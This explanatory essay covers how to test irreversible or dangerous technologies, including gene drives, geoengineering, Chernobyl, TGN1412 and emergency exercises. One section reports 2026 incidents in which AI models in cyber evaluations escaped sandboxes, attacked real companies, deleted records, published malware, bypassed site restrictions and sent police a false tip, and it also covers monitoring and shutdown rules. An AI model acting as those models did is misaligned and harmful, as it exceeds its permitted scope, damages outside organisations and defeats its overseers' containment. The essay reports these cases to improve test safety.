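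### Longer trials, registries and mechanisms

Running a trial for longer helps with harms that are slow but fairly common, as with rofecoxib. Researchers don't always have to delay a product to do this if they keep records of who received it. In the 1970s, researchers at Chicago traced the children of women in the 1953 DES trial and found that abnormalities of the reproductive organs were more common in those whose mothers had taken the drug rather than the placebo. The trial was too small to reveal the cancer but large enough to show this difference. Researchers can't make such a comparison for leaded petrol, because everyone breathed the same air.

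A registry, a lasting record of who used a product or developed a disease, can cover far more people than a trial. Herbst and colleagues began one in 1971 for the cancer linked to DES, which helped to establish how often the cancer occurs and the age at which it usually appears. Researchers can't calculate a risk from cases alone. They also need the number of people exposed and the date of each exposure, so that they can separate people who escaped harm from those who have not yet had time to develop it. For common diseases, they also need a comparison group, and people who choose a product may differ in health from those who don't.

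Reasoning about mechanisms can give a warning before anyone has been hurt, as it did for CFCs. It is less reliable for predicting benefits, since the doctors who prescribed encainide also had a plausible mechanism. Even an incomplete understanding of a mechanism can show what to measure and how long the harm might last. Molina and Rowland did not foresee the hole over Antarctica, but they knew that CFCs would stay in the air for decades, so waiting for a measured loss of ozone would mean decades of further damage.

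## Phased testing of technologies that spread or cannot be withdrawn

CFCs stopped building up in the air once companies stopped making them, but some technologies keep spreading after the last release. The best-studied example is the gene drive, a genetic change that an animal passes on to far more than the usual half of its offspring. Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that spread malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. But a gene drive released in a small trial may spread beyond the trial area.

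### How a gene drive spreads

Chromosomes come in pairs, and a mosquito passes on one of each pair, so a gene on only one of them normally reaches half the offspring. The most-studied design, a homing drive, raises that share. It carries the gene for an enzyme that cuts DNA and a guide that directs the enzyme to the matching place on the other chromosome. In the cells that make eggs and sperm, the enzyme cuts the chromosome that lacks the drive. The cell repairs the cut using the intact chromosome as a template, which copies the drive onto the cut chromosome.

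If this copying succeeds with probability c, a parent with one copy of the drive passes it to this share of its offspring:

(1 + c) / 2

With c = 0.9, the share is 95%. Suppose the drive does no harm and mosquitoes mate at random. If a share p of chromosomes carries the drive in one generation, the share in the next is:

p + c × p × (1 − p)

The gene drive starts on one chromosome in 1,000 and reaches 45% of chromosomes after ten generations and 97% after thirteen, which is roughly a year for malaria mosquitoes. An ordinary gene with no advantage would stay at about one in 1,000.

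A drive can spread even if it harms its carriers. When the drive is rare, its share multiplies each generation by (1 + c) × (1 − s), where s is the fraction of offspring that carriers lose. With c = 0.9, the drive spreads if s is below 47%. Researchers can therefore use a drive to shrink a mosquito population, for example by making females sterile if they inherit two copies. In 2018 Kyrou and colleagues at Imperial College London reported that such a drive had wiped out caged populations within about a dozen generations. Other drives would leave the mosquitoes alive but unable to transmit malaria.

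The World Health Organization's *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021) describes gene drives in which crosses between modified and wild mosquitoes do badly. Such a drive spreads only if modified mosquitoes at first make up more than a threshold share of the population, probably at least 25%. Around a village with 10,000 wild mosquitoes, researchers would have to release more than 3,300 modified ones.

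A homing drive can have a threshold close to zero. *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool* (James, Collins and colleagues, 2018) cites analyses in which releasing a few mosquitoes gives a drive more than a 50% chance of becoming established, meaning only that some copies would still exist somewhere months or years later. Even a low chance per mosquito can produce that figure. If each of ten escaped mosquitoes had a 7% chance of founding a lasting line, there would be a 52% chance that at least one did.

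### The WHO's four phases

The WHO's testing sequence covers all genetically modified mosquitoes and resembles the phases of a drug trial:

| Phase | Where | What researchers must show before going further |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Laboratory, then larger indoor cages | The modification works and is stable, the mosquitoes can survive and compete for mates, and the risks of going outdoors are acceptably low |
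| 2 | Large outdoor cages, a small isolated release, or both | Local mosquitoes become fewer or less able to carry the parasite, with no sign of harm |
| 3 | A series of larger open releases | Fewer people become infected or ill, under varied conditions |
| 4 | National use | The benefit lasts and monitoring finds no new harm |

Each step also needs approval from regulators and ethics committees, and acceptance by local residents. There is no universal standard for passing a step, so developers set targets in advance. The National Academies' *Phased Testing and Scientific Approaches to Reducing Potential Harms of Gene Drives*, a chapter of a US report, gives a hypothetical set of targets in which more than 95% of the target species would take up the gene drive, less than 1% would cross with neighbouring species over ten generations, and the target population would fall by more than 60% within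 a year.

The sequence suits a modified mosquito that has no gene drive. If a phase 2 release goes badly, researchers stop releasing insects and the modification gradually disappears from the population. With a low-threshold drive, a phase 2 release may be permanent before researchers have measured its effect on human disease.

### Deciding before the first release

James and colleagues, a working group of mosquito researchers, ethicists and policy specialists, adapted the WHO's 2014 version of these phases to low-threshold drives in Africa. Their main change was to make the end of contained laboratory testing the major decision point. They took the idea from biological control, in which governments release an insect or disease to attack a pest and can't expect to get it back.

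Under their standard, developers must have good reasons to believe that the drive will do no more harm to human health than unmodified mosquitoes of the same genetic background, and no more harm to the ecosystem than conventional mosquito control. The second requirement is less strict than it sounds, because conventional control includes insecticides that kill many other species.

The group treated an outdoor cage as equivalent to a small release because mosquitoes might escape, and advised developers to seek permission for both at once. Where the species could survive outdoors, a single drive mosquito found outside the laboratory would count as a failure of containment. Field testing would then expand continuously from an isolated site, perhaps the size of one village. Evidence of harm to human health would end the testing. Researchers would have insecticide ready on site, but spraying becomes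 less likely to reach every carrier as the drive spreads.

Deciding early makes sense if a release may be impossible to reverse, but regulators must then make the most important decision using evidence from cage experiments and computer models. James and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory work can't answer some questions about ecological effects. They recommend monitoring for those effects in the field, by which time it may be too late to prevent them.

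In 2022 and 2023, developers of the most advanced drives met to plan the first field trials. Their proposals, published in 2024, split phase 2 into two parts. Researchers would first check whether the drive becomes more common and spreads. No wild mosquito carries the drive before the release, so this part would need only one or two release sites and no control group. Researchers would then check whether the drive reduces the number of mosquitoes or the share that carry the parasite. Phase 3 would test whether it reduces malaria. The second part of phase 2 and phase 3 need comparison sites, because a dry year can also reduce both mosquitoes and malaria.

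The gene drive will eventually reach the villages used as controls. In the developers' illustration, it advances 20 kilometres a year for two years, so the control villages are about 40 kilometres away. A circle of that radius covers about 5,000 square kilometres. After five years at the same speed, a drive released in one village would cover 31,000 square kilometres, about the area of Belgium.

The developers suggest an adaptive trial, in which researchers agree beforehand how to respond to early results. For example, if the drive were detected farther away than the model predicted, they would set more traps beyond that point. Regulators could also approve the larger releases at the outset, on condition that the first one succeeds. These rules would help researchers learn from a drive that spreads too fast, but would not enable them to withdraw it.

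### Substitutes for an open release

Developers of a gene drive can first release a version that dies out. The simplest version carries the same genetic modification without the drive. Another option is a daisy drive, a chain of genetic elements in which each element makes the next one spread. Nothing makes the first element spread, so it disappears, then the second stops spreading, and so on along the chain.

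Researchers can use self-limiting versions to train staff, see how modified mosquitoes survive outdoors and test an antimalarial gene on local parasites. But researchers can't use them to learn what happens when a modification persists for years across a region. Self-limiting versions are also not an obvious replacement for the full drive, since James and colleagues knew of no modelling in which a self-limiting version appreciably reduced malaria across sub-Saharan Africa.

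A second gene drive could in principle disable or overwrite the first. The WHO reports that some methods of stopping a drive have worked in laboratory fruit flies. But the National Academies point out that a reversal drive would leave the cutting enzyme's gene in the wild population, where it might cause further problems. The reversal drive would also be hard to recall once released. Undoing a genetic change doesn't necessarily restore species that have declined because of it. James and colleagues suggest getting any genetic remedy approved together with the original drive, so that it is available when needed.

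Large cages can imitate natural temperature, humidity and light, but they protect mosquitoes from much of what kills them outdoors. They also hold too few mosquitoes to show rare events. Suppose one mosquito in a million has a mutation that stops the enzyme from cutting. A cage of 1,000 mosquitoes has about a 1% chance of containing such a mutant over ten generations. A wild population of ten million would have about ten mutants in every generation, and natural selection could favour their descendants.

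Models can extend the cage results to a whole region, and researchers can check parts of these models by marking ordinary mosquitoes, releasing them and seeing where they turn up. But nobody can compare a model with a drive that has spread in the wild, so its central prediction goes beyond the conditions in which anyone has validated it. The National Academies call it naïve to assume that modelling and past biological control are enough to predict how a drive will affect natural communities.

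Islands have real weather and predators, and the surrounding water acts as a barrier. However, James and colleagues cite genetic evidence that neither lake nor ocean islands isolate malaria mosquitoes completely, and boats and aircraft can carry them. An uninhabited island would be of little use because the main target species feeds almost entirely on people. Island mosquitoes may also be less genetically varied, which would make it easier for a gene drive to become established there than on the mainland.

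### The escape from Wardang Island

Australia lost control of a biological agent during an island trial. In 1991 scientists began high-security laboratory tests of a calicivirus that kills European rabbits, a serious pest in Australia. They exposed about 30 other species to it and found no sign of disease. In March 1995 they began trials in pens on Wardang Island, a few kilometres off the coast of South Australia, to see how the virus spread among rabbits in more natural conditions.

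By October the virus had left the pens and reached the mainland, probably carried by flies. Within weeks it was killing rabbits hundreds of kilometres away, and efforts to contain it failed. By a common estimate, it killed ten million rabbits in eight weeks. The trial was supposed to help the government decide whether to release the virus, but the virus was already widespread by the time officials approved a release in 1996.

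In July 1997, New Zealand refused permission to import the same virus. Some farmers smuggled it in anyway, and officials confirmed its presence in August.

The virus did no obvious harm to other species, and native plants recovered in many areas where rabbits had grazed. Although the island quarantine failed, the outcome was consistent with the laboratory safety tests. This supports James and colleagues' view that the main safety decision should come before any field trial. It is only one case, though, and a harmful virus would have been just as hard to withdraw.

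### Gene drives in late 2026

By late 2026, nobody had reported releasing a gene drive mosquito into the wild. *Malaria control*, a November explainer from the science news site SciDev.Net, describes the research as nearing Africa.

Target Malaria, an international group led from Imperial College London, had gone furthest in field testing. It released sterile modified male mosquitoes in Burkina Faso in 2019 and, in August 2025, fertile males that father mostly sons. Neither type had a gene drive. Later that month, the government ordered the project to stop all its work in the country. Target Malaria had spent more than a decade building laboratories and consulting villages there, but it still lost political permission before it could release mosquitoes with a gene drive.

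Tanzania's Ifakara Health Institute works with Imperial on a project called Transmission Zero. In December 2025 the team reported that it had modified local mosquitoes to suppress malaria parasites taken from infected children. These mosquitoes carried only part of a gene drive, and that part copies itself only when another strain supplies the cutting enzyme. allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026) reports support for the approach at a scientific conference in Arusha in June. A University of California team has been preparing for a possible island trial in São Tomé and Príncipe.

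Developers argue that delay also leads to deaths, particularly as mosquitoes become resistant to insecticides. African governments are divided. The African Union's development agency has supported the research, but Burkina Faso decided against it. *WHO issues new guidance for research on genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021), from the US health research foundation FNIH, quotes the agency's adviser Aggrey Ambali welcoming the guidance.

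Opponents, including the ETC Group and Friends of the Earth, want a moratorium on releases. They argue that nobody can recall a drive and that one country cannot consent on behalf of its neighbours. The second objection is difficult to answer with better trial design. Under the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on modified organisms, a country must notify other countries that might be affected by an unintended spread, but they have no veto. James and colleagues recommend regional approval instead, which would give neighbouring governments a say but could also let one of them hold up a treatment that others want.

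Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* argues that countries need evidence to weigh the benefits of these mosquitoes against the risks. Laboratories can supply some of it, but evidence about malaria in people would require a release large enough to affect transmission, and that release is what the governments are trying to decide on.

### Solar geoengineering

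A small gene drive trial may turn into a large one, whereas the problem with solar geoengineering is that a small trial may reveal almost nothing about the effect of a large one. In the most-discussed version, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it would form droplets that reflect sunlight. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did this and cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two.

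Alan Robock and colleagues argued in *A Test for Geoengineering?* (2010) that nobody can test the climate effect without something close to full deployment. One reason is that sulphur added to an existing cloud of droplets tends to make the droplets larger, so they reflect less sunlight for their weight and fall sooner. Neither a small release into clean air nor a single volcanic eruption can show how strong this effect would be after years of spraying.

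The other reason is the natural variation in climate. Global temperature varies from year to year by about σ = 0.1°C around its trend. Suppose researchers compare the average of N years before a test with the average of N years during it. Treating the years as independent, a cooling of d stands out by two standard errors when:

N = 8 × (σ / d)²

A cooling of 0.1°C takes eight years to detect, and a cooling of 0.05°C takes 32. These figures are optimistic, because warm and cool years tend to cluster. Regional rainfall varies much more than global temperature, and a change in the monsoon is one of the most serious possible harms. Robock and colleagues warned that a test large enough to measure such effects could disrupt food production for a great many people.

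Douglas MacMynowski and colleagues replied in 2011 that a test could use less than the full dose if it ran for long enough. This relaxes Robock's conclusion somewhat, but such a test would still change the climate of the whole planet for years. Most supporters of field research have a more modest aim, which is to learn how droplets form behind an aircraft, how particles react with ozone, and whether other materials would work better than sulphur. Experiments too small to affect the climate can help to answer these questions and correct the models, although researchers would still have to rely on the models to predict the climate's response.

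Even small experiments have met strong opposition. Harvard researchers planned to release up to two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon and measure how it behaved. They called off a 2021 test flight in Sweden, which would have released nothing, after objections from the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region. Harvard ended the project in 2024. Critics worry mainly that each successful experiment could make a larger one seem more acceptable.

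In May 2025 the British research agency ARIA announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including several possible outdoor experiments. One would use a balloon to expose tiny samples of mineral dust to the stratosphere, then bring them back. Others would thicken Arctic sea ice or spray seawater to brighten clouds. Stardust, a private company, raised $60 million later that year and planned to begin outdoor tests in 2026. Florida made it a crime in 2025 to release substances into the air to alter the weather or the amount of sunlight.

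A small test of reflective droplets in the stratosphere would be much easier to abandon than a gene drive, because most of the droplets would fall out within a year or two of stopping. Full deployment would be harder to stop. If greenhouse gases had kept building up while the droplets hid their effect, most of the hidden warming would arrive within a decade or two of stopping.

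## Accidents caused by tests

Critics of Harvard's balloon flight worried less about the flight than about the larger experiments it might lead to. Other trials have directly caused serious harm. A trial can go wrong in ways nobody foresaw, and it can be more dangerous than normal use because testers may turn off protections, create unusual conditions or give people something no one has ever taken.

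### The turbine test at Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test of a safety measure. If the plant lost outside power, its diesel generators would need up to a minute to start running the cooling pumps. Engineers wanted to know whether a turbine slowing down after losing its steam could power the pumps until then.

The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency that specialists call INSAG-7, reconstructs what happened:

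1. On the afternoon of 25 April, operators disconnected the emergency cooling system, as the test plan required. The electricity grid then asked for more power, which delayed the test by about nine hours, until the night shift.
2. At 12:28 am, the reactor's heat output fell to 30 megawatts. The plan called for 700 to 1,000. Operators got it back up to only 200, and to do so they pulled out most of the control rods, which slow the reaction by absorbing neutrons.
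3. They went ahead at 200 megawatts with all eight main pumps running, which left the cooling water close to boiling.
4. At 1:23:04, they cut off the turbine's steam, and the four pumps it powered began to slow.
5. At 1:23:40, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Power surged, and the reactor exploded within seconds.

The shutdown button made things worse because of the reactor's design. The control rods had graphite sections below them. As the rods entered from the top, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so for a few seconds, shutting down the reactor increased the power there. The extra heat turned water into steam, which also absorbs fewer neutrons than water, and this raised the power further. Soviet designers had known about the rod problem since tests at another plant in 1983, but had not corrected it.

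The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core. A timeline in NEI Magazine, a nuclear industry journal, puts the figure at eight shortly before the test. The operators could not have known this, because the plant's computer took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the number.

According to NEI Magazine, Soviet officials argued in 1986 that only flagrant violations of the rules could have turned weaknesses in the Chernobyl reactor's design into a disaster. INSAG-7 criticised the operators but put much more of the blame on the design. It noted that the reactor was in a state that the procedures did not cover and that no independent safety body had studied.

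The protections the crew turned off probably mattered less than the first accounts suggested. Emergency cooling could not have stopped a surge that lasted seconds. Operators had also blocked a signal that would have shut down the reactor when the turbine lost its steam, reportedly so they could repeat the test if it failed. The signal would have sent the rods in 36 seconds earlier, but the rods would still have had the same flaw.

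Accounts also differ on whether the test itself started the surge. INSAG-7 says the slowing pumps let more steam form and were at least part of the cause. Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer who supervised the test, objected in NEI Magazine that the flow had fallen by only 10% and the automatic controls had kept the power steady. If he was right, the test put the reactor in a dangerous state but the shutdown set off the explosion. In *How it was*, he conceded that the safety section of the test plan "did look blank", but maintained that the necessary precautions were in place.

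### Castle Bravo

Few people expected the test at Chernobyl to be dangerous. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb, planned for a dangerous test but underestimated the explosion. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, they expected a yield of about 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8. The bomb released 15 megatons when they detonated it at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954.

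The bomb used a new solid fuel containing two forms of lithium. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* explains that 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which the designers expected to provide the fusion energy. Most of the rest was lithium-7, which they thought would contribute little. But The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People* describes how neutrons from the explosion turned lithium-7 into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses very easily.

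The range of 4 to 8 megatons did not allow for this reaction because the model itself was wrong, as was the strength formula for the Sleipner platform.

The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows only with the cube root of its energy:

(15 / 6)^(1/3) ≈ 1.36

Blast damage therefore reached about 36% further than planned, which a generous safety distance could cover. Fallout was a bigger problem, because a larger explosion makes more radioactive material and the wind can carry it a long way. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* reports that fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and exposed islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The boat was outside the danger zone the United States had announced, and one of its 23 crew died that September.

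The test was meant to check whether the designers understood the new fuel, but the safety plan depended on their already understanding it. For the remaining tests in the series, the United States enlarged the danger zone to about 850 miles across. According to Los Alamos, public anger over the accident contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space.

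### The first people to take TGN1412

TGN1412 was an antibody that activated immune cells. Its developer, TeGenero, hoped it would treat leukaemia and arthritis. On 13 March 2006, researchers at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave it to people for the first time. *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested* (Day, 2006) reports that all six healthy volunteers who received it had multiple organ failure. They all survived. The Scientist's *Drug effect blamed in UK trial* reports that two others, who received a placebo, had no such reaction.

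TeGenero had based the dose on monkeys, which had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The standard method divides this by 3.1 to allow for the difference between the species, then by 10 for safety:

50 ÷ 3.1 ÷ 10 ≈ 1.6 milligrams per kilogram

The company chose 0.1 mg/kg, a sixteenth of the permitted dose. The monkeys used to test the drug were a poor guide to its effects in people, so this dose was less cautious than it looked. Scientists later found that, in that species, the immune cells mainly responsible for the human reaction lack the drug's target.

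A different calculation starts from what the drug does in the human body. The share of its targets that an antibody occupies is roughly:

C / (C + K)

Here C is the antibody's concentration in the blood, and K is the concentration at which it occupies half its targets. For TGN1412, a dose of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram made C about ten times K, so the drug occupied about 91% of its targets. For the drug to occupy only 10%, C would have to be a ninth of K, which takes a dose of about 0.001 milligrams per kilogram. By this measure, the volunteers received about a hundred times a cautious first dose.

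The researchers also gave the doses about ten minutes apart, and the first volunteer began to feel ill soon after the last one was treated. If they had waited two hours after the first dose, they would probably have harmed one person instead of six. According to *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design*, the British regulator found that the researchers had followed the agreed plan and given the correct dose. The regulator did not comment on whether they should have treated one person at a time.

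An expert group led by the immunologist Gordon Duff advised giving the first dose of a high-risk drug to one person and waiting for any reaction before treating others, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. In 2007, the European Medicines Agency issued guidance that also asks developers of such drugs to work out the lowest dose likely to have any effect in people and consider it when choosing the first dose.

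Staggering the first dose protects volunteers only if the harm is common and appears quickly. In a 2016 trial in Rennes, France, a volunteer fell ill after five daily doses of the drug BIA 10-2474 and went to hospital that evening. The next morning, staff gave the other five people in the group another dose. The first volunteer died and four of the others developed neurological symptoms. Waiting after the first dose would not have prevented this, but a rule to stop dosing when anyone went to hospital could have reduced the harm. The European Medicines Agency revised its guidance the following year.

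### AI models that left their tests

AI companies test whether new models can carry out cyberattacks so that they can add suitable safeguards before release. To measure the models' full ability, they often run these tests with some safeguards removed and rely on isolated computers, called sandboxes, to prevent harm.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a sandbox during a test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that the models broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

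OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Each model's task was to break into a fictional target, and its instructions said it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, it did. The first search missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August:

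| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
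| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | Eventually stopped |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |

In July, Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. The models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic said in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated reasoning. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model usually carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued in most reruns.

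Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. It has since searched 481 million records and found no other case as serious. METR is conducting an independent investigation.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. For example, Claude worked around access restrictions and submitted a sensitive form. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case a model sent the police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

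Other companies had similar accidents. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that a Meta model reached real organisations during testing. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies.

### OpenAI's second pause

After the July incident, OpenAI paused training for two weeks and set a rule for stopping future runs. Under the rule, described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), monitoring tools were to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff could not confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they had to pause the run.

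On 20 September, an OpenAI model that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that the company promised not to resume until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tried to break through its own defences. It resumed training on 1 October.

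Under the containment rules that OpenAI published in November, a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a research job to stop, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the model's output must then end within 35 seconds. The 35 seconds start when staff give the order, so the limit doesn't help if an alarm fails or staff hesitate. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI also relies on monitoring because the July incident showed that isolation was not enough.

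### Checking the test plan

Someone outside the team can check a test plan for dangers the team has overlooked. The Chernobyl staff treated their test as mainly electrical, so reactor specialists outside the plant did not assess what it might do to the core. But outside review is not enough, since the British regulator had approved the TGN1412 trial. PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* (2006) reports that Duff's group wanted regulators to have access to independent specialists. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that staff from METR and three other organisations would examine the company's models and safeguards from the inside.

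Teams also need to decide what would make them stop a test while they are not yet under pressure to finish it. The Chernobyl test plan specified a minimum power, but after a long delay the crew went ahead well below it. Such a limit works better if someone with no stake in completing the test can enforce it. Automatic limits avoid the pressure but can break, as OpenAI's did, so engineers should trigger the shutdown on purpose before they depend on it.

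Containment needs a separate check before each run. Anthropic's incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs in its first search, or about one in 23,500. If the risk was the same in every run, staff who watched the first 1,000 closely would have had a 96% chance of seeing nothing wrong. But they could have found the open connection in minutes by testing it directly.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside testers to verify that the sandbox is isolated before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, since a successful escape could otherwise cause the accident they want to prevent. Anthropic also advises telling a model not to use the internet instead of telling it that it has no access. If someone has left a connection open, the instruction still applies, but a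 model that was told it has no access may conclude that real websites are part of the exercise.

Not every test needs all these precautions. Duff described the safety record of clinical trials in general as excellent. The precautions make most sense for tests that could harm outsiders or that involve something entirely new.

### What isolation costs

Stronger isolation usually makes a test less realistic. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. But the newer models did this only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how they would behave on the real internet. It can't safely find out by repeating the original accident.

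Some testers accept more risk to get a more realistic result. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own tests, and the model took unauthorised actions in those too. Australian scientists moved their rabbit virus from the laboratory to pens on Wardang Island for a similar reason, and it escaped. Anthropic still allows internet access in some outside tests, but first works with the testers to check whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task.

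Caution also takes time and money. If drug researchers start at a hundredth of the starting dose they would otherwise have chosen and triple it with each new group, they need five increases to reach it. OpenAI's monitoring adds 20% to its computing overhead during development, according to eWeek.

Testers can sometimes avoid this trade-off by isolating parts of the system that don't affect the answer. The engineers at Chernobyl wanted to measure how long a turbine could power the pumps after losing its steam. The turbine would have slowed down the same way if they had shut down the reactor first.

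## Wargames and tabletop exercises for plans that cannot be tried

A government can ask people to act out the decisions that its plan for a war or a hurricane requires. It can't find out whether the plan would work by isolating part of the event, as the engineers at Chernobyl could have isolated their turbine.

In a wargame, players represent opposing sides. Each side decides what to do, umpires or written rules determine what happens, and both sides decide again. Appleget, Kline and Burks complain that too many people in the US Department of Defense think wargames are computer simulations. A computer may calculate how many ships a missile attack sinks, but people decide whether to attack. An opponent who is free to choose can do something the planners never considered.

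In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through their response to a scenario. There is usually no opponent, and the organisers introduce new events from a script. A functional exercise is more realistic because staff use their normal operations centres, forms and computer systems, but no troops or patients move.

### Problems, not forecasts

Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, argues that a game can reveal possibilities but can't predict a war, because too much depends on chance and on the enemy's choices. Players may discover a flaw in a plan, a shortage of supplies or a gap in the chain of command. They may also learn a simple fact. In one homeland security game, a state agency learned that it would not get federal help after a disaster unless it formally requested it. Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, doesn't count an event as a wargame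 if it produces only a record of what people said.

Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, add that players gain "synthetic experience" by having to act and then deal with the consequences, which may prepare them for the stress of a real crisis even if its details differ. Their main example is the US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s, which helped train the commanders who won the Pacific war. But those officers had plenty of other training, and there is no comparable group who never played.

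The designers' assumptions can also mislead players. In Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack on the United States, each infected person was assumed to infect ten others. At that rate, one case leads to 1,000 new ones in the third round of infection, compared with 64 if each person infects four others, which is closer to many estimates from past outbreaks. Former senator Sam Nunn, who played the president, later told Congress how desperate the players had felt. Perla and McGrady think the higher rate exaggerated the danger, but the designers replied that too low a rate would also have misled people.

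Perla and McGrady call another error the "sanitary fantasy", in which designers leave out embarrassing failures by their own side. A game about the Iraq war, for example, would probably not have included American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib.

### Hurricane Pam

In July 2004, more than 300 officials met in Louisiana to plan for Pam, an imaginary hurricane that floods New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's 2006 report on Katrina, compares the two.

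State officials first asked for money for a plan in 2000. When the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) finally paid for one, they had only six weeks to prepare, so they held the exercise first and used it to write the plan. To save money, they cut six of the 14 topics, including evacuation before the storm, which other plans already covered. FEMA then postponed a follow-up session because it could not find $15,000 for travel.

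| What participants planned for | What happened in Katrina |
|---|---|
| Rescue crews would take people to the nearest dry ground, and others would move them on | Crews rescued thousands, but many people waited for days without food, water or transport |
| Temporary medical centres would assess the people rescued | Staff opened these centres and treated survivors there |
| 600 buses and 1,200 drivers would be ready 50 hours before the storm | No level of government arranged them |
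| Hospitals would lose power with patients still inside | Planners had not worked out how to evacuate them |

Pam's scenario overstated the death toll, with 67,000 deaths compared with fewer than 2,000 in Katrina, but the exercise was a good guide to the problems. Participants knew about the shortage of buses a month before Katrina, when they estimated that transport planning was less than 10% complete. The day before the storm arrived, FEMA staff read through the draft plan and found federal tasks nobody had dealt with.

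Officials who took part believed the response would have been worse without Pam. The head of the company that ran the exercise told the Senate that it had saved lives, though she had an obvious interest in saying so. The drafts clearly shaped the rescue work, but nobody can know how crews would have managed without them. The Senate's full report, *Hurricane Katrina*, concluded that officials had successfully used some of the exercise's ideas but ignored many of its warnings.

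### Crimson Contagion

In August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran a four-day functional exercise about a new bird flu. It involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, 110 million Americans were likely to become ill, according to HuffPost.

HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists problems that became familiar in the COVID-19 pandemic a few months after the exercise. HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no way to assign tasks to other departments. It did not have the more than $10 billion it would immediately need for vaccines and supplies. American factories could not make enough masks, syringes or vaccines, and other countries would compete for imports. States didn't know how to request supplies, and they closed schools at different times, which confused people.

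HuffPost, citing The New York Times, reported that the Trump administration had done little about many of these lessons. But HHS completed the report in January 2020, the month doctors confirmed the first American case of Covid-19. Officials had time by then to clarify who was in charge, but not to build a mask industry.

Federal agencies had received earlier warnings. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) counted 74 exercises on biological threats involving more than one federal agency between 2009 and 2019, but the agencies did not routinely work together to look for recurring problems.

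The exercise was also a poor guide to parts of the Covid-19 response. HHS had concluded that FEMA's disaster fund would probably be unavailable, because the law did not define a flu pandemic as a major disaster. In March 2020, the president used that law to declare a nationwide emergency, and FEMA took over coordination from HHS. A fault in the government's own laboratory test also delayed the search for early Covid-19 cases, and the report's key findings don't mention a problem of this kind.

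### Millennium Challenge 2002

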